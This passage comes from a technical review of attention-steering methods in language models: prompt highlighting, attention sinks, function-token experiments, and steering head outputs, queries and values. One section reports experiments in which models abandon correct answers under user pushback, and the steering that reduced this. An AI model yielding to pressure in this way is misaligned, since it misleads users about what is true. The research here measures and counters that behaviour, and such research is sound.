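| PRISM-Δ | 99.2 | 89.6 | 99.4 |

Random directions produce most of the gain here, so learning the directions matters less than making the marked keys stand out in suitable heads. In Gemma 3 12B, however, random directions reached only 63% on the new facts, while learned ones reached 99%. Marking words with asterisks helps Qwen3, although it lowered LLaMA 7B's rate of valid JSON from 60% to 19%. Newer models may respond better to ordinary formatting.

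Ge and colleagues report that their methods match or beat the best earlier method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The count excludes AdaSEKA, a slower version of SEKA that chooses among several sets of directions for each prompt. On the pronoun-changing task with Gemma 3 4B, AdaSEKA scored 93.8% and the better version of PRISM-Δ scored 90.2%. PRISM-Δ has a clearer advantage in text quality. On the occupation task, SEKA lowered Qwen3 4B's fluency score from 4.64 to 3.68, while PRISM-Δ lowered it only to 4.13.

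Highlighting also helps with long prompts, in which models often overlook information in the middle. Ge and colleagues gave 30 passages to Qwen3 8B, one of which contained the answer, and marked most of the middle ones. Accuracy, averaged over seven positions of the passage with the answer, rose from 46.7% to 50.3% with SEKA and 52.7% with PRISM-Δ. The marks narrowed the search without revealing which passage contained the answer. When Li, Niu and colleagues marked all 30 passages, accuracy for answers in the middle rose little or fell, because the marks no longer favoured some passages over others.

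| Method | What it changes | Which heads | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | attention weights | chosen by profiling on labelled tasks | no |
| SpotLight | attention scores | all | no |
| InstABoost | attention scores | all | possible in principle |
| SEKA | keys | those above a threshold | yes |
| PRISM-Δ | keys, optionally values | all, with different weights | yes |

The entry for InstABoost follows from the attention formula. If every query gets an extra component of √d, and every key gets an extra component of δ for marked words and 0 for others, the usual calculation gives q · k / √d + δ, and no weights have to be stored. This would also work for PASTA, which is also a constant bias in the heads it selects. SpotLight is harder to adapt because its bias depends on the current share of attention, which has to be computed first.

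### Where the added attention comes from

Some of the attention that marked words gain comes from the start-of-text token, which has no useful content. Models direct a large share of their attention to this token, which researchers call the attention sink. The usual explanation is that each head's attention shares must sum to one, so the attention must go somewhere even when no word is relevant.

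In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from the sink in Ultravox, an audio language model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives audio of six people speaking in turn and has to describe what one of them talks about. To direct it to a chosen speaker, Das selected 100 heads whose attention moves with the question. In these heads, Das added a bias B to the attention scores of the chosen speaker's segment and subtracted B from those of the other five segments.

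The model described the chosen speaker in 98.7% of trials at B = 5 and 99.0% at B = 10,000, so raising B above 5 barely improved accuracy. At B = 5, only 17.3% of the chosen segment's gain in attention came from the other speakers, while 41.6% came from the prompt text and 41.2% from the attention sink. At B = 2, 82.1% of the gain came from the other speakers.

The softmax formula predicts this kind of shift. Suppose a head starts with the invented shares in the second column.

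| Position | Before | B = 2 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen segment | 2% | 14% | 77% |
| Other five segments | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Text of the prompt | 44% | 42% | 11% |
| Attention sink | 44% | 42% | 11% |

At B = 2, about 71% of the gain in attention comes from the other segments. By then they have almost no attention left to lose, so at B = 5 only 13% comes from them, and the rest comes from the prompt and the sink.

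Methods that only add a bias to the marked words would take attention from the sink even at low strength, because every unmarked position loses the same proportion of its attention. If the sink holds half of the unmarked attention, it supplies half of the gain. That may do less harm than taking attention from words the model needs, but it can also activate a head that would otherwise have contributed little, which is different from shifting the head's attention between words. Das suggests biasing the sink alone to see how much of the steering remains, but hasn't run that test. The measurement covers 100 selected heads in one audio model, so the exact fractions won't carry over to text models in which every head is steered.

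### What emphasis cannot add

Changing the attention weights only changes the proportions in which a head mixes the tokens' existing values. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, describe the head's output as a convex combination, meaning a weighted average with positive weights that sum to one. If two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), a head can produce (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5), but never (2, 0) or (1, 1). Adding a steering vector can produce outputs outside this range. The limit isn't strict for the whole model, because later layers can compute new features from the changed mixture, but they still have to compute them from the same text.

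Prompt highlighting makes a model give more weight to text already in its prompt, such as a neglected instruction or a fact that contradicts its training. The prompt "The capital of Russia is" contains no request for Chinese, so emphasizing its words would not reliably produce a Chinese answer. The "Speak Chinese" feature can produce one because it adds a direction from outside the prompt. To get the same result through attention, the user would have to add "Answer in Chinese" to the prompt and highlight it.

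Even when a request is written in the prompt, making the model attend more to it may not help if the problem isn't a lack of attention. When Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on more complex instructions, it helped most with structure, such as output formats and punctuation, but not with requirements to be helpful or supportive. They suggest that meeting those requirements depends more on the model's abilities than on how much attention it gives to the request.

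## Does drawing attention to function tokens help?

Prompt highlighting relies on a user to mark the important words, but a program can mark function tokens automatically because they come from a fixed list. If function tokens such as commas and prepositions do collect the context, making a model attend to them more might help it use that context. Dangal and Shakya first ran several experiments on whether function tokens matter to four small base models (GPT-2, OPT 1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA 3.2), then tested whether increasing attention to those tokens helps.

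### The relay chain

Average attention falls quickly with distance. In GPT-2, tokens 10 places back receive 52% less attention than tokens 5 places back, and tokens 80 places back receive 92% less. In OPT, the drops are 38% and 82%. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that the softmax causes part of this, since only tokens late in a text have anything 80 places back, and their attention is split among more tokens.

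Dangal and Shakya propose a relay chain to explain how a model could still use distant text. Each function token gathers context from within a limited radius, and later function tokens gather that context from earlier ones. The chain works only if function tokens are close enough together, so they measured how much ordinary text lies within the radius of one. They set the radius at 60 tokens for articles, 35 for punctuation and 25 for prepositions. Each category covered 83% to 89% of the other tokens, and all three together covered 96% to 98%.

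The coverage figures show that a relay chain could exist in ordinary prose, but they are not evidence that models use one. If one token in ten were a preposition and the tokens were in random order, any 25 tokens would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of including at least one. The radii also come from a substitution experiment in which articles and punctuation mostly showed no special role.

### Replacing function tokens

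In the substitution experiment, Dangal and Shakya picked a content word in a Wikipedia passage as the target. They replaced every preposition, article or punctuation mark with a newline in a window before the target, and measured the change in the target's probability. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content tokens. The table shows the average change in probability and, in brackets, the number of window lengths at which replacing function tokens lowered the probability more than the control did.

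| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA 1B | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −0.022 (7 of 20) | −0.020 (8 of 21) | −0.054 (2 of 21) |
| Prepositions | −0.028 (7 of 20) | −0.012 (0 of 21) | −0.088 (16 of 21) |
| Punctuation | −0.009 (0 of 20) | −0.009 (1 of 21) | −0.026 (0 of 21) |

Only prepositions in OPT clearly matter more than ordinary words. Dangal and Shakya attribute this partly to how the models represent position. OPT learns a separate vector for each absolute position, whereas LLaMA includes the distance between two tokens when it matches query to key, so it may not need function tokens as reference points. GPT-2 also learns a vector for each position but doesn't show the effect, which they attribute to it having 12 layers rather than OPT's 24. Two explanatory factors could fit almost any pattern across only three models.

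The OPT result, 16 out of 21, is also less clear than it seems. With a window of 5 tokens, replacing prepositions lowered the target's probability by 0.064, while replacing content tokens lowered it by 0.126. With a window of 60, replacing prepositions had the larger effect, 0.095 compared with 0.068. Dangal and Shakya interpret this reversal as evidence of the relay chain. But the long window contains the short one, and two thirds of the drop from replacing prepositions had already appeared at 5 tokens.

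The control also gets weaker as the window grows. The experiment always replaces the prepositions right next to the target, but if the control tokens come from the same window, more of them will be far from the target, where they matter less. Replacing the content token nearest to each preposition would be a fairer control. The weaker control can't fully explain the result, because the same procedure shows no advantage for prepositions at any of the 21 lengths in LLaMA 1B. Still, the advantage of prepositions in OPT is mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, and estimates of the damage varied by up to a factor of two between runs with identical settings.

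Replacing punctuation with a newline is a poor test of whether models use punctuation, because the newline is also a function token and marks a boundary just as a comma does. The near-zero counts for punctuation may therefore only show that the two are interchangeable. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) deleted such tokens instead, and scores on a knowledge test and a long-context test fell consistently, even when GPT-4o removed only the tokens it classified as safe to delete. So models do use these tokens, though these results alone don't show that they use them more than other words.

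### Inserting commas

Dangal and Shakya also added commas to the text. Their most successful rule inserts a comma between any two adjacent content words, which they treat as an approximate clause boundary. The control inserts the same number of random content tokens at random positions. When the target was 80 tokens away, the commas lowered its probability in GPT-2 by 0.007, and the random tokens lowered it by 0.029. In both GPT-2 and OPT, commas reduced the target's probability significantly less than random tokens did at every distance from 40 to 80 tokens.

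Dangal and Shakya call this a causal benefit and suggest placing commas at clause boundaries in prompts. But in these two models, adding commas still made the prediction worse than leaving the text alone. It is not surprising that commas did less harm than random words, since a stray comma disrupts a sentence less than a stray noun does. For LLaMA 1B, the average change at 70 and 80 tokens was slightly positive. Dangal and Shakya describe this as harm, but by the convention they use for GPT-2 it would be a small gain.

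The rule also finds few real clause boundaries. It would turn "the old stone bridge collapsed yesterday" into "the old, stone, bridge, collapsed, yesterday". It worked better than inserting commas every 10 or 20 tokens, but that can't be because its commas followed the syntax.

Only LLaMA 3B improved by a large amount. Commas 50 tokens before the target moved it up an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 places for random tokens. The target must therefore have started thousands of places down on average, so the model hardly expected it. Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the improvement differed from zero rather than from the control. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reviews experiments in which long strings of meaningless tokens improved performance on some tasks, so even a real gain may not depend on anything specific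 to commas.

### Relay-Aware Attention

Relay-Aware Attention (RAA) is the most direct test of the relay chain. It adds a constant δ to the attention scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. Dangal and Shakya tried δ = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows the largest effects they report at any distance, in percentage points.

| Model | Runs | Largest gain | Largest harm | Their verdict |
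|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.33 | not reported | no effect |
| LLaMA 1B | 2 | not reported | not reported | no effect |
| OPT | 5 | 2.82 | 1.53 | mixed, about zero overall |
| LLaMA 3B | 2 | not reported | 5.03 | preliminary sign of harm |

In OPT, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and fell by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. The effect was significant at three individual distances (p = 0.003, 0.013 and 0.019). Testing a distance every five tokens at all four strengths would make about 70 comparisons, and three or four of those should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the "mixed" effect could be noise.

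The evidence of harm in LLaMA 3B comes from two runs, and the weakest bias produced the largest measured harm. A δ of 0.1 can raise a token's attention by at most 10.5%, so it is hard to see why it would do more harm than a δ of 2.

It is also unclear what the percentage points measure. The only percentage degradation Dangal and Shakya define is how much attention falls with distance. If that is also the outcome here, the experiment tests whether RAA flattens the attention curve, not whether the model predicts better. They describe the outcome as behavioural, so it is probably some change in prediction, but a reader can't tell how large a gain of 2.82 points is.

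### How far did the attention move?

Before interpreting the null results, Dangal and Shakya checked that RAA had changed attention. With δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five places back rose 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in LLaMA 1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

The softmax formula predicts a much larger increase. (The calculations from here on are arithmetic, not results from the study.) If function tokens hold 40% of the attention, the same as their share of text on Zhang and colleagues' list, a bias of 2 should raise that to 83%, slightly more than double. Dangal and Shakya's shorter list covers less text, so the expected increase would be larger still. To get an increase of only 20%, we need

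e² ÷ (1 − a + ae²) = 1.2

which gives a starting share a of 81%. The two measured increases imply starting shares of 84% in OPT and 78% in LLaMA.

Such high shares are hard to reconcile with the attention sink at the start of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the sink on texts of 64 tokens. The first token received more than 30% of the attention in 77% of the heads of GPT2-XL and 99% of the heads of LLaMA 3 8B. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that it received more than 80% in about 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The first token's average share across all heads must therefore be at least about 37%, which leaves at most about 63% for all other tokens. Dangal and Shakya used smaller, related models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

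If the sink is on the list of function tokens, it would receive most of the effect of the bias, leaving little for the other tokens on the list. This may happen in some models. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the first full stop is also a sink in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but in Llama 3 8B only the first token is. A sink that isn't on the list lowers the function tokens' starting share of attention, which brings their relative gain closer to the maximum of e², or about 7.4 times.

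Averaging over heads could explain part of the discrepancy. Suppose one head gives function tokens 95% of its attention and another gives them 5%. A bias of 2 raises these shares to 99% and 28%, so the average rises from 50% to 64%, a relative increase of 27%. If both heads had started at 50%, the relative increase would have been 76%. The increase is smaller in the first case because the head at 95% accounts for most of the initial average and has almost no room to rise.

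The most likely explanation is that the check averaged over all tokens, not only function tokens. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is the same as its average attention to all tokens at that distance, and LLaMA's 0.0112 is close to its average of 0.0110. Suppose the sink starts with 20% of the attention, function tokens with 32% and content tokens with 48%. With a bias of 2, these shares become 7%, 78% and 16%. Function tokens gain 143%, but all tokens other than the sink gain only 17% on average, which is about what Dangal and Shakya measured in OPT.

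In that case, RAA moved far more attention than Dangal and Shakya report, and its failure to help is stronger evidence against the relay chain. If the bias really moved attention by only a fifth, the test was weak. Measuring attention to function tokens and content tokens separately would show which is true. The measurements would also need to cover longer distances, because Dangal and Shakya checked attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are at 40 or more.

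### Do attention weights show what causes an output?

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes where a model attends rather than determining how well it predicts. Their conclusion extends an older debate, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little.

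One reason is that a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. For example, a comma with a weight of 0.4 and a value of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.2, while a noun with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 4 contributes one of length 0.4. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in the encoder BERT. Commas and full stops received a lot of attention but contributed little, because their values were short after multiplication by the head's output matrix. More common words generally had shorter values, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length.

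If this also holds in decoders, RAA shifts attention from tokens that contribute more to those that contribute the least. Gu and colleagues found short value vectors in decoders, but for the first token, not for commas. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes methods that do nearly the reverse of RAA. They move attention from sinks to meaningful words, and reportedly improve accuracy.

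Redundancy is another reason. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model still preferred "blooming" to "made". A score of 1 means the preference was the same as in a sentence with only the flower, and 0 means it was the same as in a sentence with only the bed. Across 46 such sentences, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The model still mostly treated the flower as the subject, so other parts of the network must have supplied that information. The heads had no significantly greater effect than random heads on the choice between such word pairs, although they had a somewhat larger effect than random heads on the full next-token distribution.

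An important input can also receive little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found that, in a transformer trained on a number theory problem, the position with the largest causal effect received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined.

But attention weights do carry causal information if one knows which heads to read. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted random parts of prompts and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. They then fitted a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted these changes. On new prompts, this worked about as well as methods that need new deletions for each prompt, while a plain average over heads could be quite inaccurate. Dangal and Shakya average over all heads and bias all heads equally, so they could miss a few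 heads in which attention to function tokens matters.

Their last experiment tests whether the fall-off of attention limits retrieval. The prompt contains four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of the names. A trial succeeds if the model ranks the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Attention lost by 80 tokens | Success at 10 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
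|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA 1B | 90% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT | 82% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

Of the three models, those that lose less attention retrieve better, as one would predict from the fall-off. Dangal and Shakya are therefore mistaken in saying that the difference between LLaMA and OPT contradicts this prediction. Three models that differ in size and training can't establish a causal link, but these results aren't evidence against one.

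Comparing distances within one model supports their conclusion better. OPT gives a token 80 places back about 70% less attention than one 10 places back, yet it finds the right name more than twice as often at the longer distance. However, the facts are also further apart in the longer texts, which may make them easier to distinguish. GPT-2 and its smaller version, distilgpt2, score below chance at every distance, perhaps because they favour the most recent name, which is always wrong.

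### What the hidden states contribute

Dangal and Shakya argue that if attention to function tokens doesn't matter, the tokens must be useful because of the context accumulated in their hidden states (the activations at those positions). They use this to explain why inserting commas seemed to help and RAA did not. A new comma gives the model another position to compute at, while RAA only increases attention to states that are already fixed.

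However, RAA also changes the hidden states, because it acts in every layer. By layer 10, a comma's state already reflects nine layers of altered attention. Later tokens can only access that state through attention, so its effect on them can't be independent of attention. It is more defensible to claim that these models already attend to function tokens enough to extract the relevant information from them.

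Testing that claim requires changing the hidden states directly, which none of Dangal and Shakya's experiments does. Tigges and colleagues did this when they held the attention weights fixed and replaced the values at commas, and the model's predictions changed considerably.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They trained all three to solve short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, at a single layer, they zeroed either the activations at full stops and question marks, to test whether these were necessary, or all the other activations, to test whether punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's.

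Much of the effect in GPT-2 comes from the question mark, which ends the puzzle and so has the same confound as Zhang and colleagues' newline. Full stops in the middle of the puzzle were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

Swapping activations gives cleaner evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from a different puzzle, then asked about that puzzle's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the other puzzle about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was negligible in Gemma. So a full stop can hold a usable summary of the sentence before it, but only in some models and mainly around one layer.

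Function tokens can also receive information that the model stored at another token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies 16 heads in a vision-language model that carry information to a colon. The researchers kept the attention fixed and replaced values these heads read with values from another run. Replacing only the value at the token for a shape switched the model to the answer implied by the other run's values in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% when they replaced only the value at the question mark. Here the colon receives information mostly from a content token, not from another function token as the relay chain would suggest.

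The failure of RAA is less relevant to steering because Dangal and Shakya measured prediction and retrieval, not control of a trait. The negative result for Gemma is more relevant because Zhang and colleagues' newline steering worked in a model from the same family. Newline steering can evidently work even if the model doesn't store much at punctuation without intervention.

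## Which part of an attention head is best to steer?

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights. Researchers can also add a steering vector to an attention head's queries, keys or values, or to its output, the weighted average of values that the head passes on to the residual stream. Most have chosen the output.

### Choosing heads with a probe

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the standard method for steering head outputs. They wanted LLaMA models to do better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. They ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on separate questions and steered only the top ones:

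x ← x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the truthful direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ. The strength α is measured in standard deviations, so a head that normally varies little along θ also moves little. With α = 10, a head with σ = 0.3 shifts by 3 and a head with σ = 0.05 shifts by 0.5. The method leaves all the other heads unchanged, which is meant to make it less intrusive than steering a whole layer.

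Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li, Patel and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. Some trade-off is hard to avoid, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement but is unhelpful.

A later replication on a newer model reversed that trade-off, making answers more informative but less often true. Torop and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 3.1 8B with mean-difference vectors and tuned it to maximize the share of answers that are both true and informative, which rose from 46.1% to 67.1%. The steered model answered more of the questions, raising the share of informative answers from 65.0% to 92.6%, but the share of true answers fell from 80.7% to 73.7%.

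The replication also gives little evidence that a few heads are enough. When Torop and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of heads, they selected 10 for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA but all 1,024 for the open-ended version.

Todd and colleagues also built their function vectors from head outputs, by combining the average outputs of the heads that had the largest causal effect on the task.

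### Three heads for style

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering at the Source* that steering the residual stream degrades text because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far. A mean-difference vector measured there picks up information unrelated to the trait, and steering strongly amplifies that information. They therefore looked for the place where a trait first appears.

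The experiments covered six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each persona, the models answered 20 questions under five system prompts for the persona and five against it. The steering vector is the mean-difference vector for the two sets of answers.

They computed this vector before and after every attention block and compared the directions. In Qwen, the direction in the residual stream turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20 and hardly changed from then on. In Llama, this happened at layer 14. They then measured how much each head in those layers contributes:

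contribution of head i = (head i's part of the vector) · (the whole attention block's vector)

The parts add up to the whole vector, so the contributions add up to its squared length. For example, if the squared length were 100, three heads might contribute 40, 30 and 25, and all the others together 5. A head whose part points against the whole vector has a negative contribution.

In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. The researchers gave Qwen a system prompt asking for a persona and zeroed the highest-scoring heads in layer 20, then in two more layers. The persona largely disappeared, but zeroing random heads did not have this effect. Coherence and scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed stable, so these heads seem to matter much more for style than for knowledge.

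To compare places to steer, they varied the steering strength at each one and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table gives the average trait score that each place can reach while coherence stays at 80 or above. The last column shows results for suppressing a trait, where higher is also better.

| Steered part | Qwen, more humorous | Llama, more "loser" | Llama, more hallucination | Llama, less humorous |
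|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, end of layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Residual stream, after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| Three heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 88.7 |

Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The comparison covers many steering strengths, so no method did worse merely because its strength was poorly chosen.

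The most informative comparison is between steering the three heads and steering the whole attention output. Adding every head's own vector at the same strength is the same as adding the attention block's vector, because the heads' vectors sum to the block's. Torop and colleagues' results are consistent with this: when their search selected all 1,024 heads, the method scored 67.1% on open-ended TruthfulQA, the same as steering every layer's attention output. If the three-head and whole-output conditions act on the same layer in Qwen, the rise from 28.9 to 60.7 must come from leaving out the other heads, which supports the idea that those heads contribute mostly noise.

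The three exceptions in Llama are the attempts to make it more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. The hallucination result is hard to interpret because the judge also lowers the coherence rating for hallucination, so an answer can hardly score high on both hallucination and coherence.

Standard quality tests missed much of the damage. Even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the original for every persona except hallucination. Perplexity didn't predict the loss of coherence either, which is a reason for caution about experiments that rely heavily on it.

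The three heads may also be specific to models of this size. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, Izawa and colleagues also found heads of this kind, but they were spread over several layers.

### Heads that respond to disagreement

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered head outputs to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. In their test, the model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones.

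They trained probes to recognize sycophantic exchanges from the residual stream, the MLP (the small network that follows attention in each layer) and single heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. They then steered each part along its probe's direction, using the same formula as Li, Patel and colleagues. The table shows the results in percent for Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B.

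| Intervention | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Gemma, right second answers | Llama, sycophancy rate | Llama, right second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| System prompt to stay truthful | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
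| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

Steering the heads gave the lowest rate of abandoned right answers in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that was its size, the number of right answers Llama abandoned fell from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84. In Gemma, the number fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance.

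Gemma's gain in right second answers also came only partly from reduced sycophancy. Steering added 18 right second answers, but 10 of them were corrections of wrong first answers, and only 8 were right first answers that the model kept. In Llama, all of the gain came from keeping right answers. But a random direction also lowered Llama's sycophancy rate by 9 points, a third as much as the probe's direction did.

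The results carried over only partly to other tests. On MMLU questions, steering reduced Gemma's sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4%, but on the science test ARC the rate barely changed (52.4% to 51.5%). Llama's rate fell by 5 to 7 points on both.

An accurate probe doesn't necessarily give a useful direction for steering. A probe on the residual stream can recognize sycophancy almost perfectly, yet steering along its direction did nothing for Gemma, and in Llama it did no better than steering the heads in a random direction. The probe can rely on any difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic exchanges, such as an apology, even if that difference doesn't cause the model to change its answer. In one steered reply, Gemma still apologizes and tells the user they were right to question it, but correctly repeats that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*.

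#### What the heads attend to

Genadi and colleagues measured how much Gemma's heads attend to each part of the dialogue while the model writes its second answer. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes concentrated on the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, whereas the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly.

They suggest that steering reduces attention to these passages, but it more likely cancels some of the information that the head passes on about the disagreement. They add the vector to the head's output, after the head has computed its attention weights, so steering can't change what that head attends to, although it can affect heads in later layers. Changing what the head attends to would require steering its query.

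They also compared the sycophancy direction with the truthful direction of Li, Patel and colleagues. Steering along the truthful direction made both answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 within a head, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

### Rescaling heads without a vector

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a head's output by −1 to suppress a topic or by 5 to promote it, without using a steering vector. This only works if the head already specializes in the topic, so most of the method consists of finding such heads.

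The search uses the rows of the matrix that produces the token scores. Each row is a direction that makes one token more likely. Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for a list of words, such as country names, and try to rebuild the head's outputs from them. They pick the row that best matches the outputs over many prompts, fit it, subtract the result and repeat, typically 50 times. The more of the variation in the head's outputs these rows explain, the more the head specializes in the topic. When the search uses the full vocabulary instead of a word list, it picks the rows for "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February" for one head in Mistral 7B.

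Reversing the eight heads most specialized in countries, out of about a thousand, noticeably hurt Mistral's answers to trivia questions about countries and hurt its other answers less. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens, a simpler method that scores each head by how strongly its output points towards the words on the list, hurt both kinds of answer equally.

Basile and colleagues also reversed heads linked to toxic words, on two sets of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table shows the number of toxic outputs relative to the unmodified model.

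| Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, web prompts | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 32, web prompts | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 8, engineered prompts | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 32, engineered prompts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The figures for random heads are medians over ten sets, each with the same number of heads in the same layers as the chosen set. Unlike the random directions in the sycophancy experiment, this control tests the choice of heads. It also makes it less likely that toxicity fell only because reversing heads damages text. The advantage over the logit lens is smaller, and there is no advantage with eight heads on the engineered prompts.

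Rescaling a head has an advantage over adding a fixed vector because its effect depends on the input. A steering vector for colour would add the same direction whatever an image contained. Basile and colleagues rescaled 16 heads linked to colours in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images. Reversing the heads changed the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying them by 5 instead led the model to describe a black and brown dog in a pink sweater.

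For colours, sentiments and quantities, reversing 16 heads removed almost all the related words from the captions, which kept more than 80% of their original score for agreement with human descriptions. But rescaling can't introduce a trait, such as answering an English question in Chinese, unless some head already expresses it a little.

### Queries, values and keys

Torop and colleagues moved the intervention inside the head with DISCO, a method that adds mean-difference vectors to the queries, the values or both. Their Proposition 1 gives the exact effect on the head's output.

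Start with the query. Let q be the query at the current token, and add αq\* to it, where q\* is the steering vector. The score for token i before scaling becomes

(q + αq\*) · kᵢ = q · kᵢ + αq\* · kᵢ

so every token gets a bonus that depends on its own key. The softmax turns sums of scores into products, which means that the ratio between the attention weights w of any two tokens changes by a simple factor:

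new wᵢ ÷ new wⱼ = (wᵢ ÷ wⱼ) × exp(αq\* · (kᵢ − kⱼ) ÷ √d)

Suppose keys have d = 64 entries, so √d = 8, and αq\* · (kᵢ − kⱼ) = 8. The exponent is then 1 and the factor is e, about 2.72. If token i had 0.25 of the attention and token j had 0.75, their ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.91, so token i gets about 0.48 and token j about 0.52.

Query steering is therefore similar to prompt highlighting, except that nobody marks any words. The vector q\* raises attention to every token whose key points in its direction. It also shares highlighting's limit, since it only changes the proportions in which the head mixes existing values. (Query vectors can also come from optimizing sparse features instead of from a difference of means.)

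Value steering has no such limit. If every value gets the same addition βv\*, the head's output becomes

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ + βv\*) = Σ wᵢvᵢ + βv\*

because the weights sum to one. Steering all the values is therefore the same operation as steering the head's output, and any difference in results must come from the choice of vector, strength and heads. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, each value vector also serves four heads, so one addition shifts four outputs at once.

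Adding γk\* to every key changes every token's score by the same amount, γq · k\*. The softmax cancels this shared change, so the attention weights stay the same. Torop and colleagues therefore left key steering out of their experiments.

#### Rotary position encoding

The proof omits rotary position encoding, which both of Torop and colleagues' models, LLaMA 3.1 and Gemma 2, use. This encoding rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its position before the model compares them. Torop and colleagues state that minor modifications would extend their arguments to this case.

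That is true for values, which the model does not rotate. It is also true for queries, with the small change that the keys in the exponent are rotated by their distance from the current token. Two tokens with the same key can therefore get different bonuses if one is further away.

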